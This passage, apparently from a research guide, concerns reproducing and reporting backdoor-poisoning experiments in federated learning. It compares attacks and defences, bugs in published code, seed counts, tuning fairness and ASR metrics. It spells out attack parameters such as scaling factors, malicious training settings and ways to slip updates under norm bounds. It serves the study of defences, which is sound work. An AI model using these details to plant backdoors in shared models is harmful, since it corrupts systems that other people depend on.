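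5. Reproduce the undefended attack, and test the malicious client's local model before the server combines the updates. If the ASR is low there, the fault lies in the trigger, the labels or the local training. If it is high there but low in the global model, check the scaling factor, the server learning rate and the number of poisoned updates. If the ASR matches but the lifespan doesn't, check the benign clients' learning rate schedule.
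6. Add the defence with its parameters set so that it does nothing, such as a trim count of zero or an enormous norm bound. The result should match the undefended run. If it doesn't, the defence's code also changes something else, often the server learning rate or the clients' weights. Then use the published parameters, first without attackers and then with them, and log which updates the server rejects or shortens.
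7. Only now change a setting.

Without the clean run, an experimenter can mistake a weak model for a secure one. *When Does Trust Help?* reports a low attack success rate (ASR) for undefended averaging on one of its network-intrusion datasets and attributes it to a poor classifier rather than to robustness.

*DOPA* (2025) presents a backdoor attack that needs only one malicious client. For each competing attack, it searched for settings that reproduced the originally reported results. This avoids comparing against unfairly weak configurations, but matching the results doesn't show that the conditions match. For example, a scaling factor that is too high can offset a learning rate that is too low. If a bug inflated the original result, tuning a corrected version to match it makes the attack stronger than it actually was.

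### Missing code and conflicting settings

Lachnit and Karame searched leading conferences between 2019 and 2024 and found 182 papers on federated attacks and defences. Of these, 31 proposed a new backdoor attack on the kind of federated learning described here, and 20 of the 31 had public code. Anyone who wants to repeat one of the other 11 attacks has to rebuild it from the text and choose a value for any setting the text omits.

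A published result can be hard to rerun even when the code is public. Lachnit and Karame moved the four attacks they tested into a single framework and had to modify two of them to fit their threat model.

They also compiled the settings of the 15 attacks that targeted classification and had code. Where a paper and its code differed, they recorded the code's value. The table shows ten of these attacks. "Pool" means a fixed share of clients is malicious, and the other entries give how often an attacker takes part.

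| Attack | Clients / selected | Attackers | Attack rounds | Learning rate, benign / malicious | Epochs, benign / malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 100 / 10 | pool, 1% | 1 | 0.1 / 0.05 | 2 / 15 |
| Split trigger | 100 / 10 | every round | 70 | 0.1 / 0.05 | 2 / 6 |
| *Attack of the Tails* | 200 / 10 | every 10th round | all | 0.02, shrinking / same | 2 / 2 |
| *Neurotoxin* | 1,000 / 10 | every round | 250 | varies / 0.02 | 2 / 10 |
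| *Chameleon* | 100 / 10 | every round | 230 | varies / 0.01 | 2 / 3 |
| 3DFed | 100 / 100 | pool, 30% | 30 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 2 / 15 |
| A3FL | 100 / 10 | pool, 5% | 100 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 2 / 2 |
| IBA | 200 / 10 | every 10th round | all | 0.02, shrinking / same | 2 / 2 |
| DarkFed | 20 / 20 | pool, 20% | 100 | 0.1 / 0.005 | 2 / 2 |
| FCBA | 100 / 10 | every 2nd round | 27 | 0.1 / 0.05 | 2 / 6 |

Malicious clients' training settings vary much more than those of benign clients. Across the 15 attacks, malicious clients train for 1 to 15 epochs, while benign clients train for two epochs in 12 of the 14 cases with a known value. DarkFed's malicious clients use a twentieth of the benign learning rate and no momentum. The benign learning rate given for A3FL is the value after the sudden cut at the start of the attack.

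A conflict between sources can matter a lot when repeating the model replacement attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper gives six epochs for the attacker on CIFAR-10, but Lachnit and Karame list 15, presumably from the code. With 500 images and batches of 64, 15 epochs is about 120 training steps instead of 48. The attacker then multiplies the update by 100, which also magnifies any drift from the extra training.

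Some settings appear in neither the paper nor the code. Lachnit and Karame could not find the momentum, weight decay or batch size for the Optim attack in either.

Settings copied from a paper also need checking. Lachnit and Karame give the early learning rate in *Neurotoxin* and *Chameleon* as (0.199t − 0.3)/499, which is slightly negative in round 1. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because with a plus sign the rate rises from exactly 0.001 in round 1 to 0.2 in round 500.

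The table also suggests that researchers who reuse code also reuse its settings. IBA matches *Attack of the Tails* in every setting that Lachnit and Karame list. Four attacks (model replacement, the split trigger, *Chameleon* and CerP) use a weight decay of 0.005 for malicious clients, ten times the value for benign clients. Papers that share code may also share mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent implementations.

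Some researchers make reruns much easier. Qiao's *Code for the research "FTA"* (2025) is an archived copy of the code for the attack that uses a different trigger for each image. It has a version number, a licence and a permanent identifier, so later readers can cite and download the same files. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) comes with the configuration of every experiment and one script per table. Another script rebuilds the tables from saved results without any training, so readers can check the averages before rerunning the experiments.

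### Errors in published code

While building BackFed, Dao and colleagues reviewed the official code of several attacks and found bugs that made the attacks look stronger than they are. The table lists four of these bugs and how to check for each.

| Error | How it can raise the reported ASR | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger added after normalisation | the trigger can be brighter or darker than any real pixel | save the triggered image as a file, reload it and measure again |
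| Impossible clipping range for the trigger in A3FL's code | the optimised trigger can use values that no image can hold | the same |
| Faulty distance calculation in 3DFed's version of a defence | the defence misjudges which updates are unusual | compare the code's distances with ones worked out by hand |
| Same data for poisoning and testing in *Neurotoxin* | the model may have memorised the test inputs | test on triggered inputs that no client trained on |

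Normalisation rescales pixel values before training by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, a white pixel becomes (1 − 0.49)/0.25, or about 2.0. If the code writes a trigger value of 3 into the normalised image, the brightness on the original scale is 0.49 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.24, which no image file can hold. The model may learn this extreme value easily, but an attacker could not feed it to a deployed system that reads ordinary pictures.

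The same error can also weaken an attack. A value of 1, meant as white, would correspond to a brightness of 0.74, a light grey. Correcting the error could therefore raise or lower the ASR, depending on the trigger's values.

The 3DFed error concerns a different part of the experiment, the implementation of the defence. 3DFed is an attack that uses feedback to adapt to a defence, so its results depend on that defence working correctly. A defence that calculates distances wrongly may accept updates that a correct implementation would reject.

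Dao and colleagues' abstract gives the direction of the overall effect but not its size. There is some indirect evidence for A3FL, because BackFed's own version of the attack reached an ASR of 96.9% on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging. If that version uses a valid range, the attack did not need the official code's impossible range to be strong in that setting. But comparing BackFed's result with *A3FL*'s cannot measure the effect of the bug, because the learning rates, attackers and starting models also differ. Measuring it would require running the official code twice with the same seed, once unchanged and once with only the faulty line corrected. The A3FL researchers do not appear to have published a reply.

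BackFed acknowledges that benchmark code can contain errors too, such as misplaced triggers or badly tuned clustering in FLAME. If many papers use the same benchmark, such an error would affect all of them.

### Random seeds and starting checkpoints

Setting a single random seed often isn't enough to make a run repeatable. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can change from run to run. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the large numbers cancel first. Tiny rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Lachnit and Karame therefore fixed all their seeds and switched on PyTorch's deterministic operations.

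A defence can also change which clients are selected during an experiment. Some defences use random numbers to shuffle the updates, sample a subset of parameters or add noise. If they draw from the same random generator that selects the clients, the defended run will select different clients from the undefended run despite having the same seed. The defended run may then receive, for example, 280 malicious updates instead of 320. Giving client selection its own generator, or saving the list of selected clients and reusing it, prevents this.

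Getting the same number twice from the same program doesn't show that the number is typical. In *When Does Trust Help?*, increasing the number of seeds from three to six raised the average attack success rate against one defence from 0.36 to 0.48 in the test with the most uneven data.

The results of late attacks also depend on the checkpoint, the saved model from which the attack starts. BackFed's attacks on CIFAR-10 start from a model with 74% clean accuracy, while Lachnit and Karame's start from a smaller model with 86%. These models may differ in how easily they learn a backdoor, so a replication needs the original checkpoint or the full procedure for training it.

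The checkpoint must also record the round number if the learning rate depends on it. If a program loaded Lachnit and Karame's model but restarted the round count at zero, benign clients would train at 2.7 times the intended rate. The backdoor would probably fade faster, making the attack look weaker than published.

### Computing cost and private systems

One of Lachnit and Karame's main runs lasts 5,200 rounds, including 1,000 before the attack. Each round trains ten clients on 500 images each for two epochs, so the run takes 52 million image passes, equivalent to 1,040 passes over CIFAR-10. Starting from a checkpoint saved just before the attack avoids about a fifth of this work. Their search for a recommended benign setting took far more computation, with 480 runs that had fewer rounds but averaged about 1,650 passes over the dataset each.

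The experiments ran on a cluster whose machines each had either three NVIDIA A30 GPUs or eight of the more powerful H100s. A small group could repeat a few of these runs but probably not the whole search.

The defence itself can add a lot of time. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents FLPoison, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. In its timing tests on handwritten digits, most rules based on robust statistics, such as Krum and the median, took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long, and DeepSight, which inspects each client's model in detail, took 1.71 million times as long. If averaging took a tenth of a millisecond, DeepSight would need almost three minutes per round, or 14 hours for 300 rounds.

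These ratios don't carry over to other programs. In BackFed's test on handwritten characters, FoolsGold took 0.58 seconds per round and plain averaging took 0.35, a ratio of only 1.7. The two benchmarks' averaging times may include different work, and time spent on fixed steps such as loading models shrinks the ratio. Times in seconds, reported with the hardware and the steps timed, are therefore more useful than ratios.

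Results from production systems are even harder to repeat. Google's keyboard and Apple's voice assistant have used federated learning, but outsiders cannot obtain their users' data and usually don't know the current settings. Chen and colleagues report that IBM's platform includes Krum, but outsiders can't tell from this whether a particular customer has switched it on or what value of f they chose. Outside researchers can at best test a plausible range of settings on public data and report the conditions under which the attack works.

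### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark removes many of these obstacles by running every attack and defence with the same data, model and measurement code. FLPoison covers 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two data splits. Like BackFed, it has public code, including the configuration files for each method.

Blades is another benchmark, built for testing robust aggregation. Its documentation lists mainly untargeted attacks, so someone studying backdoors would have to add triggers and ASR measurements. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu et al.) studies backdoors in models that learn from networks of linked items. It varies 13 factors, including trigger size and the number of attackers, across 1,725 configurations. It reports more than 8,000 tests, an average of over four per configuration.

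Individual results can be unreliable even in a large benchmark. FoolsGold crashed in all of FLPoison's CIFAR-10 tests because its settings didn't suit the task, and DeepSight crashed in many of them. Zhang and colleagues mark these results as missing and note that attacks with many settings can fail when moved to a new dataset. A low ASR in a benchmark may therefore mean that the attack wasn't tuned for that dataset.

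Readers who rebuild FLPoison from its paper would also run into errors. The printed algorithm defines an update as the local model minus the global model but then subtracts it instead of adding it, the same sign error as in BackFed's paper. The captions of the tables showing ASR under each defence label larger values as better, although a good defence should lower ASR.

The amount of training is also ambiguous. For the algorithm closest to FedAvg, Zhang and colleagues give five local epochs in each of 500 rounds. If an epoch is a full pass over a client's data, that makes 2,500 passes over CIFAR-10. But their algorithm draws a single batch in each local epoch, which makes only 64 passes with 20 clients and batches of 64. Their clean accuracy of about 75% fits the lower figure better, since ResNet-18 usually exceeds 90% after long training.

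### One trigger, two defences and three sets of results

BackFed and FLPoison both test a fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR-10, and several of their settings match:

| Setting | BackFed | FLPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Uneven data split | Dirichlet, 0.5 | Dirichlet, 0.5 |
| Poisoned examples per batch | 20 of 64 | 20 of 64 |
| Clients | 100, with 10 selected | 20, all taking part |
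| Malicious clients per round | 1 on average | 4 |
| Server learning rate | 0.1 for defences that use one | 1 |
| Rounds | 300 of attack, after 2,300 without | 500 in total |
| Published ASR for each defence | one attack at a time | average over seven attacks |

*Defending the Edge* (2025), which proposes a new defence, also tested a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 with evenly split data. Its results for FLAME and Multi-Krum are almost the reverse of BackFed's.

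| Test | Data | ASR with FLAME (%) | ASR with Multi-Krum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackFed, fixed pattern | uneven | 84.2 | 12.2 |
| *Defending the Edge*, fixed pattern | even | 12.5 | 88.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of seven attacks | uneven | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of seven attacks | even | 21.4 | 8.3 |

FLPoison and BackFed could both be correct about FLAME, even though their results appear to conflict. The average of 20.3% covers seven attacks, so if the fixed pattern reached 84.2%, the other six would need to average only 9.7%. That is plausible because two of the seven hardly worked against any defence. The fixed pattern was also the strongest of the seven in this setting, with an average ASR of 78.8% across the defences. FLAME may therefore have a good average despite performing poorly against the fixed pattern.

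By the same arithmetic, Multi-Krum's average of 8.3% on even data means no single attack in FLPoison can have exceeded 58%. That limit is consistent with BackFed's 12.2% but not with the 88.4% in *Defending the Edge*.

The assumed number of malicious clients is the first setting to check for Multi-Krum. BackFed gave the server the true number in every round, whereas a fixed value could have been too low. BackFed's uneven data cannot explain why Multi-Krum did better there, since Multi-Krum should work better on evenly split data.

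For FLAME, the data split is a more plausible cause. Its filter compares the directions of updates, and honest updates point in more similar directions when clients hold similar data. FLPoison reports nearly equal averages for even and uneven data, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because the averages combine results from seven attacks. The number of attackers per round, the clustering settings and the amount of noise could also matter.

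A direct test would be to reproduce the 84.2% ASR with BackFed's code and settings, then switch to evenly split data without changing anything else. If the ASR fell to near 12%, the split would explain the disagreement over FLAME. For Multi-Krum, the corresponding test would be to replace the true number of malicious clients with a fixed value.

The benchmarks also differ on the split trigger, but the cause is easier to find. In BackFed, the split trigger's ASR under plain averaging was about 20 points lower than the fixed pattern's. In FLPoison, on similarly uneven data, the two triggers' averages across defences were much closer, at 71.4% and 78.8%. All four of FLPoison's attackers take part in every round, which restores the coordination that the split trigger lacked in BackFed. But FLPoison's version of the attack also scales the malicious updates, so a rerun would have to separate the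 effects of scaling and participation.

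## Designing a sensitivity test and reporting it

An experimenter who has reproduced a published result can start to vary its settings. It is best to decide in advance which settings to vary and how far, how much tuning the attack and the defence each get, how many seeds to run and which summary to report. Choices made after seeing the results can easily favour a preferred conclusion, even unintentionally.

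### Which settings to vary and over what range

The test should search the attacker's settings for the strongest attack, fix the server's settings before any attack begins, and report results separately for conditions that nobody chooses, such as the data split. If s stands for the server's settings, a for the attacker's and e for those conditions, the figure to compare is

$$R(s,e) = \max_{a}\ \mathrm{ASR}(s,a,e) \quad \text{subject to a loss of clean accuracy of at most } \varepsilon$$

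A defence is sensitive to its own settings if R changes a lot across the values of s that an operator might reasonably choose.

If a test covers only a narrow range of settings, the choice of range can determine the conclusion. *When Does Trust Help?* varied the strength of a trigger in network-traffic records and compared two defences. FLTrust favours updates resembling one trained on the server's own clean data, and RepGuard also compares the models' internal features. At a strength of 0.5, the ASR was 40% without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At a strength of 2 or more, it was close to 100% in all three cases. Researchers would therefore favour RepGuard if they tested only at 0.5, but reject both defences if they tested only at 2.

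Ranges transfer better between experiments when they are expressed in relative units. The scaling factor γ can be given as a multiple of the value needed for full replacement, the norm bound C as a percentile of benign update lengths in clean runs, and local training as a number of steps. Each range should include a value at which the setting has no effect. If the best result lies at one end, the range is too short. Some values may also be equivalent, like the neighbouring RLR thresholds that gave the same rule.

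### Why settings need joint tests

Suppose the server selects ten clients per round, and one of them is malicious and always sends an update with the largest norm allowed, C. If we ignore corrections from benign clients, and the server learning rate is η, the attack moves the model by at most ηC/10 per round, or ηC over ten rounds. Suppose also that the backdoor works once the model has moved by 0.6.

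| | C = 0.5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.25, fails | 0.50, fails |
| η = 1 | 0.50, fails | 1.00, works |

The result depends on the product of η and C, but experimenters can miss this if they change one setting at a time. If they start at η = 0.5 and C = 0.5, they will find that neither setting matters, while if they start at η = 1 and C = 1, they will find that lowering either one stops the attack.

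The usual measure of such an interaction is a difference between differences. If the ASR is 5% when the attack fails and 95% when it works, raising η adds 90 points at C = 1 and nothing at C = 0.5, so the interaction is 90 points. It would be zero if the two effects were additive. Estimating it as precisely as a single difference takes twice as many seeds, because it combines the noise of four averages instead of two.

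The full table also helps the operator choose between settings. The attacker can move the model as far with η = 1 and C = 0.5 as with η = 0.5 and C = 1. But if benign updates are about 0.3 long, neither bound shortens them, and the model learns twice as fast with the first pair.

In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) measured an interaction of this kind. When the pieces of a split trigger lay close together, as in the original attack, splitting worked no better than giving every attacker the complete trigger. When the pieces lay in the corners of the image, the split trigger did better in every seed on colour and greyscale CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, by up to 18.5 points after 100 benign rounds. Testing only one layout would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

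### Counting the runs and cutting them

Even a small joint design needs many runs. Three values of γ, four of C, three of η and two participation schemes make 72 combinations, or 360 runs with five seeds per combination.

Some of these runs are exact duplicates. Suppose the malicious update is 0.6 long before scaling, γ is 1, 10 or 100, and C is 0.25, 0.5, 1 or absent. When C is 0.25 or 0.5, the server shortens the update to the same vector for every γ, so one value of γ is enough. When C is 1, γ = 10 and γ = 100 give the same result. That leaves seven pairs of γ and C instead of twelve, and 210 runs instead of 360. Researchers should check in the logs that the unscaled update exceeds the two lower bounds in every round.

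A two-stage design saves more runs. The experimenter can run the remaining 42 combinations with two seeds each (84 runs), then repeat the ten most important combinations with six new seeds each (60 runs), for a total of 144. The ten would include the attacker's best γ at each plausible pair of C and η. The second stage needs new seeds because a combination that came first out of 42 probably did so partly by chance, so its first-stage result will be too high on average.

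A search algorithm can replace the grid when only the best settings matter. Lachnit and Karame found that NSGA-II needed about half the computation of their grid search and gave nearly identical results. But a search algorithm mostly tests promising settings, so its runs are a poor measure of sensitivity elsewhere.

### Giving both sides the same chance

The side that gets more tuning will usually look better. Part of its advantage is real, because tuning finds better settings, and part is chance. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and the ASR of a single run has a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 20 runs will then exceed the true average by about 19 points, while a competing method run once at its default setting has no such advantage. Rerunning the winner with new seeds removes the part due to chance, but only giving both sides the same amount of tuning removes the advantage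 from better settings.

The attackers' resources also need to match. The original comparison for the split trigger compared four attackers with one piece each to one attacker with the whole trigger, so it changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. In a study of 875 runs, Lian and colleagues added the missing control, in which four attackers each use the whole trigger. Going from one attacker to four raised the ASR in every seed of all 30 set-ups in which they measured it, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same four attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning budget. Most of the advantage that earlier papers credited to splitting therefore came from the extra attackers.

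Lian and colleagues describe an attacker's budget by the number of malicious clients, updates they send, poisoned examples behind those updates and trigger pixels in those examples, and by the updates' total weight in the averages. A split trigger cannot match a complete one on all of these, because each poisoned example carries fewer pixels, so the report has to state which quantities the comparison holds equal.

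Methods can share the same settings without being equally well tuned. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) built BVBench, a benchmark for vertical systems, and trained every method with the same optimiser and learning rate. When neither a method's paper nor its code gave one of the method's own settings, they chose a value with a small search on CIFAR-10 and used it for all datasets.

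This rule is simple and avoids favouritism, but it can handicap a method that needs different conditions. The attack VILLAIN reached an ASR of only 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as a model without a backdoor. Its original experiments used a different optimiser, a different network and a learning rate ten times as high. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier papers overstated such attacks. They may be right, but an attacker would retune before giving up. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs in the new environment would show how much of the drop remains.

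### Tuning a defence without knowing the attack

An operator has to configure a defence before knowing which attack will come. An experimenter who tunes a defence on one attack and then tests it against the same attack is using information that no operator has. For example, if benign updates have lengths up to 1.2 and malicious ones have length 2.0, a server that rejects everything above 1.5 will stop the attack completely, but the next attacker can get past the same threshold by sending updates of length 1.4.

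A fairer procedure is to tune the defence on clean runs, and perhaps on a few development attacks, then freeze its settings and test it on other attacks. The attacker should still be allowed to adapt to the frozen defence.

Tuning a defence on separate data prevents it from fitting the test images, but it can still fit the attack if the same attack is used for tuning and testing. Khan and colleagues separated the data this way for three of their image datasets. They split each client's examples into training, test and validation sets in the ratio 10:1:1, tuned on the pooled validation sets and reported accuracy on the test sets.

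A similar objection applies to Lachnit and Karame's recommended benign setting, because they chose and evaluated it against the same four attacks. Using one setting against all four limits the advantage this gives, but a fifth attack that they had not used to choose the setting would be a better test.

Telling the defence what the trigger looks like is the most direct form of leakage. *When Does Trust Help?* measured its effect by letting the server apply the attacker's exact trigger to clean reference data and penalise clients whose models responded. The ASR fell from 49% to 12% (p = 0.016), and ordinary performance barely changed. The paper also warns against taking the server's reference data from the clients' own data, and against using test examples to calculate the means and standard deviations that rescale the inputs.

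Some settings have no good value that an operator could find in advance, which is a weakness of the defence itself. Zhao and colleagues give VFLMonitor as an example. It looks for suspicious inputs using the k classes that each party rates most likely, and the choice of k strongly affects both its detection rate and its false alarms. The datasets in BVBench have between 2 and 18 classes. With k = 3, the check covers every class in a three-class task but only a sixth of them in an 18-class task, so no fixed k gives the same coverage across all the datasets.

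The other example is noise added to the gradients that the parties receive, because the right amount depends on the size of the gradients. On NUS-WIDE, a two-class dataset, noise reduced the average ASR from 82.8% to 54.4% and clean performance by only 2 points. A model without a backdoor would score 50% on this dataset under the study's definition of ASR, so the noise removed most of the backdoor's effect. On a four-class dataset of satellite images, where that baseline is 25%, noise reduced the ASR only from 37.3% to 33.6%, and clean performance fell by 23 points.

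For such a defence, nobody can achieve the best result over all values of the setting in practice. The report should give the result at the value an operator would choose from clean runs, and the worst result over the plausible range of values.

### How many seeds

Running both methods with the same seeds makes the comparison more precise, because the methods share the data split, the starting model and the selected clients. The experimenter takes the difference in ASR for each seed and tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. The paired t-test compares the average difference with its standard error. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only the signs of the differences and the ranks of their sizes, so one extreme run affects it less.

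The table assumes that the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points and uses the usual 5% threshold.

| Seeds | Smallest significant average difference, t-test | Lowest possible p-value, Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 points | 0.25 |
| 5 | 25 points | 0.063 |
| 6 | 21 points | 0.031 |
| 10 | 14 points | 0.002 |
| 20 | 9 points | below 0.001 |

With five seeds, the Wilcoxon test cannot reach the 5% threshold even if one method does better on every seed. Six seeds is therefore a sensible minimum when using this test.

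Three seeds can also produce a convincing difference by chance. Suppose the first three differences are 30, 32 and 34 points. They agree so closely that the t-test gives p = 0.001. If the next three are 2, −10 and 8, the average falls from 32 to 16 points and p rises to about 0.09. The differences vary far more across seeds than the first three suggested.

Something like this probably explains why *When Does Trust Help?* found a gap between a version of RepGuard and FLTrust in its three-seed pilot, but no statistically significant difference with six seeds. The six-seed average ASRs were 40.0% for RepGuard and 58.6% for FLTrust (p = 0.20), and RepGuard's ASR had a standard deviation of 27 points across seeds.

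That result does not show that the two defences are equally good. If the p-value comes from the paired t-test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 points in FLTrust's favour to 51 points in RepGuard's. Detecting a true difference of 19 points with 80% probability would take roughly two dozen seeds. Six seeds were enough to detect a larger effect on the same dataset, where FLTrust reduced the ASR from 99.9% to 58.6% (p = 0.0007).

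The two tests can lead to different conclusions. With very uneven data, RepGuard's ASR was 48% and FLTrust's was 86%, with p = 0.008 by the t-test and 0.06 by the Wilcoxon test. In an exact Wilcoxon test with six seeds, 0.06 means that RepGuard had the lower ASR in five seeds and FLTrust had the lower ASR in the seed with the smallest difference. The study also compared the two defences at eight combinations of data split and malicious share. A simple correction for eight tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00625, slightly below the t-test's 0.008. RepGuard's advantage is probably real, but more seeds are needed to confirm it.

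Experimenters should fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the difference becomes significant will eventually produce a false positive. Publishing the result for every seed takes one line and lets readers run their own tests.

### Final, peak or average

A run produces an ASR for every round, and papers reduce this series to one number in different ways. The table shows the ASR, in percent, for the last ten rounds of four invented runs.

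| Run | Final ASR | Peak | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Alternating between 0 and 100, ending at 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Rising from 10 to 100 in equal steps | 100 | 100 | 55 | 29 |
| Falling from 100 to 10 in equal steps | 10 | 100 | 55 | 29 |

The steady attack ranks third by final ASR, last by peak ASR and first by average ASR. Zhao and colleagues observed alternation on this scale. In one of their runs, the ASR fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later, so the final-round ASR depends entirely on when training stops.

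TFLlib's average over the last 10% of rounds reduces this problem. Chen and colleagues also report what they call a variance, but their formula gives a standard deviation. The printed formula for the average includes one round too many. With 500 rounds, it sums the 51 values from rounds 450 to 500 but divides by 50, so a constant ASR of 100% would come out as 102%.

The average is the best single summary if the operator might deploy the model from any late round. It does not distinguish the rising run from the falling one, so a plot of the whole series should accompany it. The peak shows only whether the backdoor ever worked, and it tends to rise with the number of rounds because each round is another chance for a high value.

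The timing of the averaging window also needs to be fixed relative to the attack. The last 10% of rounds measure the attack's strength if malicious clients stay until the end, but how well the backdoor lasts if they leave halfway through. Bouchiha and colleagues found that strength and durability can differ. Most defences reduced the peak ASR of the IBA attack on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, compared with CIFAR-10, but the backdoor's lifespan stayed above 40 rounds for nearly all of them.

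The spread of results across rounds of a single run cannot replace the spread across runs with different seeds. Neighbouring rounds share nearly the same model, so 50 rounds of one run are far from 50 independent measurements.

Finally, the ASR depends on which test inputs are counted. Lian and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, so a good clean model scores close to zero. Zhao and colleagues include them and give every class equal weight, so the ASR of a model without a backdoor, averaged over all possible targets, is one divided by the number of classes. An ASR of 50% therefore indicates a strong attack under the first definition, but under the second it is the average for a two-class model with no backdoor.

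Attacks that split the trigger need separate measurements for the pieces, because a defence that stops only the full trigger could leave a working backdoor behind. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, the ASR for the most effective single piece was a median of 86% of the ASR for the full trigger in models trained on pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger.

### A reporting list

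The list below covers the settings that have caused confusion in published work. The right-hand column gives example entries for an invented experiment where the server clips the updates to a norm bound and then takes a trimmed mean.

| Item | Ambiguity it removes | Invented experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Server formula | whether η multiplies a mean or a sum, and whether declared dataset sizes matter | new model = old model + 0.5 × trimmed mean of the clipped updates; equal weights |
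| Scaling factor γ | whether the attack undershoots or overshoots, and whether it scales the update or the whole model | γ = 20, applied to the update; full replacement under plain averaging needs 10/0.5 = 20 |
| Norm bound C | whether the bound is tight for this task, and what counts towards the length | fixed at 0.4, the median benign length in three clean runs; trained parameters only |
| Trim count b or assumed number f | whether b applies to each end, and whether the server knew the true number | b = 2 at each end; the true number averages 1 and varies by round; the server does not know it |
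| Benign clients' settings | how strongly honest training counteracts the backdoor | learning rate 0.05, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005, 5 epochs, batches of 32 (80 steps) |
| Malicious clients' settings | whether the attacker trains longer or faster | the same, but 10 epochs (160 steps); 10 poisoned examples per batch |
| Schedules | whether a learning rate changes when the attack starts | all rates constant; attack in rounds 1,001 to 1,300, then 300 rounds without it |
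| Participation | how many poisoned updates the server receives | 10 of 100 clients malicious; 10 selected at random; 281 to 322 poisoned updates per run |
| Data split | which version of the Dirichlet method, and whether client sizes vary | CIFAR-10; 500 images per client; class shares drawn for each client, with parameter 0.5 for every class |
| Seeds | whether the difference could be chance | six, the same for every method; client selection has its own random generator |
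| Tuning budget | whether one side had more attempts, or saw the test attack | defence: 12 settings on clean runs; attacker: 12 settings against each defence; new seeds for final runs |
| Clean accuracy without attack | whether the defence damages the model | 84.1% with plain averaging, 82.7% with the defence |
| Results under attack | which rounds and inputs the figures cover | ASR on non-target images, last 30 attack rounds: 64% (standard deviation 11 between seeds, 6 between rounds); peak 81%; 1.5% before the attack; median lifespan 22 rounds, counted to the last round above 50%; clean accuracy 82.0% |
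| Code version | whether later edits or library updates changed the result | exact commit, library versions, starting checkpoint, configuration files and logs for every round |

These entries let a reader check the experiment without running it. For example, a reader can work out that the scaling factor hardly matters here, because the server shortens every scaled update to a length of 0.4. The reader can also work out that the trim count is too low in about 6% of rounds, when the server selects three or more malicious clients.

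### What existing checklists already require

General checklists cover several of these items in broad terms. In its 2025 checklist, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks whether a paper gives its data splits and training settings and explains how the researchers chose them. It also asks for error bars or significance tests with the source of variation, the computing resources used, and code and data with instructions. These questions cover seeds, the data split, client settings, the code version and part of the tuning budget. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason.

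The checklist has no questions specific to federated learning. A researcher could answer "yes" to every question without reporting whether η multiplies a sum or a mean, how many malicious clients took part in each round, or whether the server was given that number.

Researchers have proposed lists that fill some of the gaps. Zhao and colleagues ask for results across seeds and epochs, the resources each method uses, and a test of how much the method depends on prior knowledge or tuning. *When Does Trust Help?* recommends a sweep of trigger strengths, results without knowledge of the trigger, and paired tests over several seeds. Lian and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for attack and defence papers. Their survey suggests that one is needed, since 12 of the 19 studies they examined gave no results for the rounds after the attack ended.

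In artefact evaluation, reviewers check the code itself. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's badge scheme, they can certify that a paper's code and data are publicly available, that the code is documented and runs, and that an independent team obtained the main results. These checks would catch a missing file or a number that the code cannot produce, but not an unfair setting. For example, the code for A3FL could pass all of them even though the benign learning rate drops when the attack begins.
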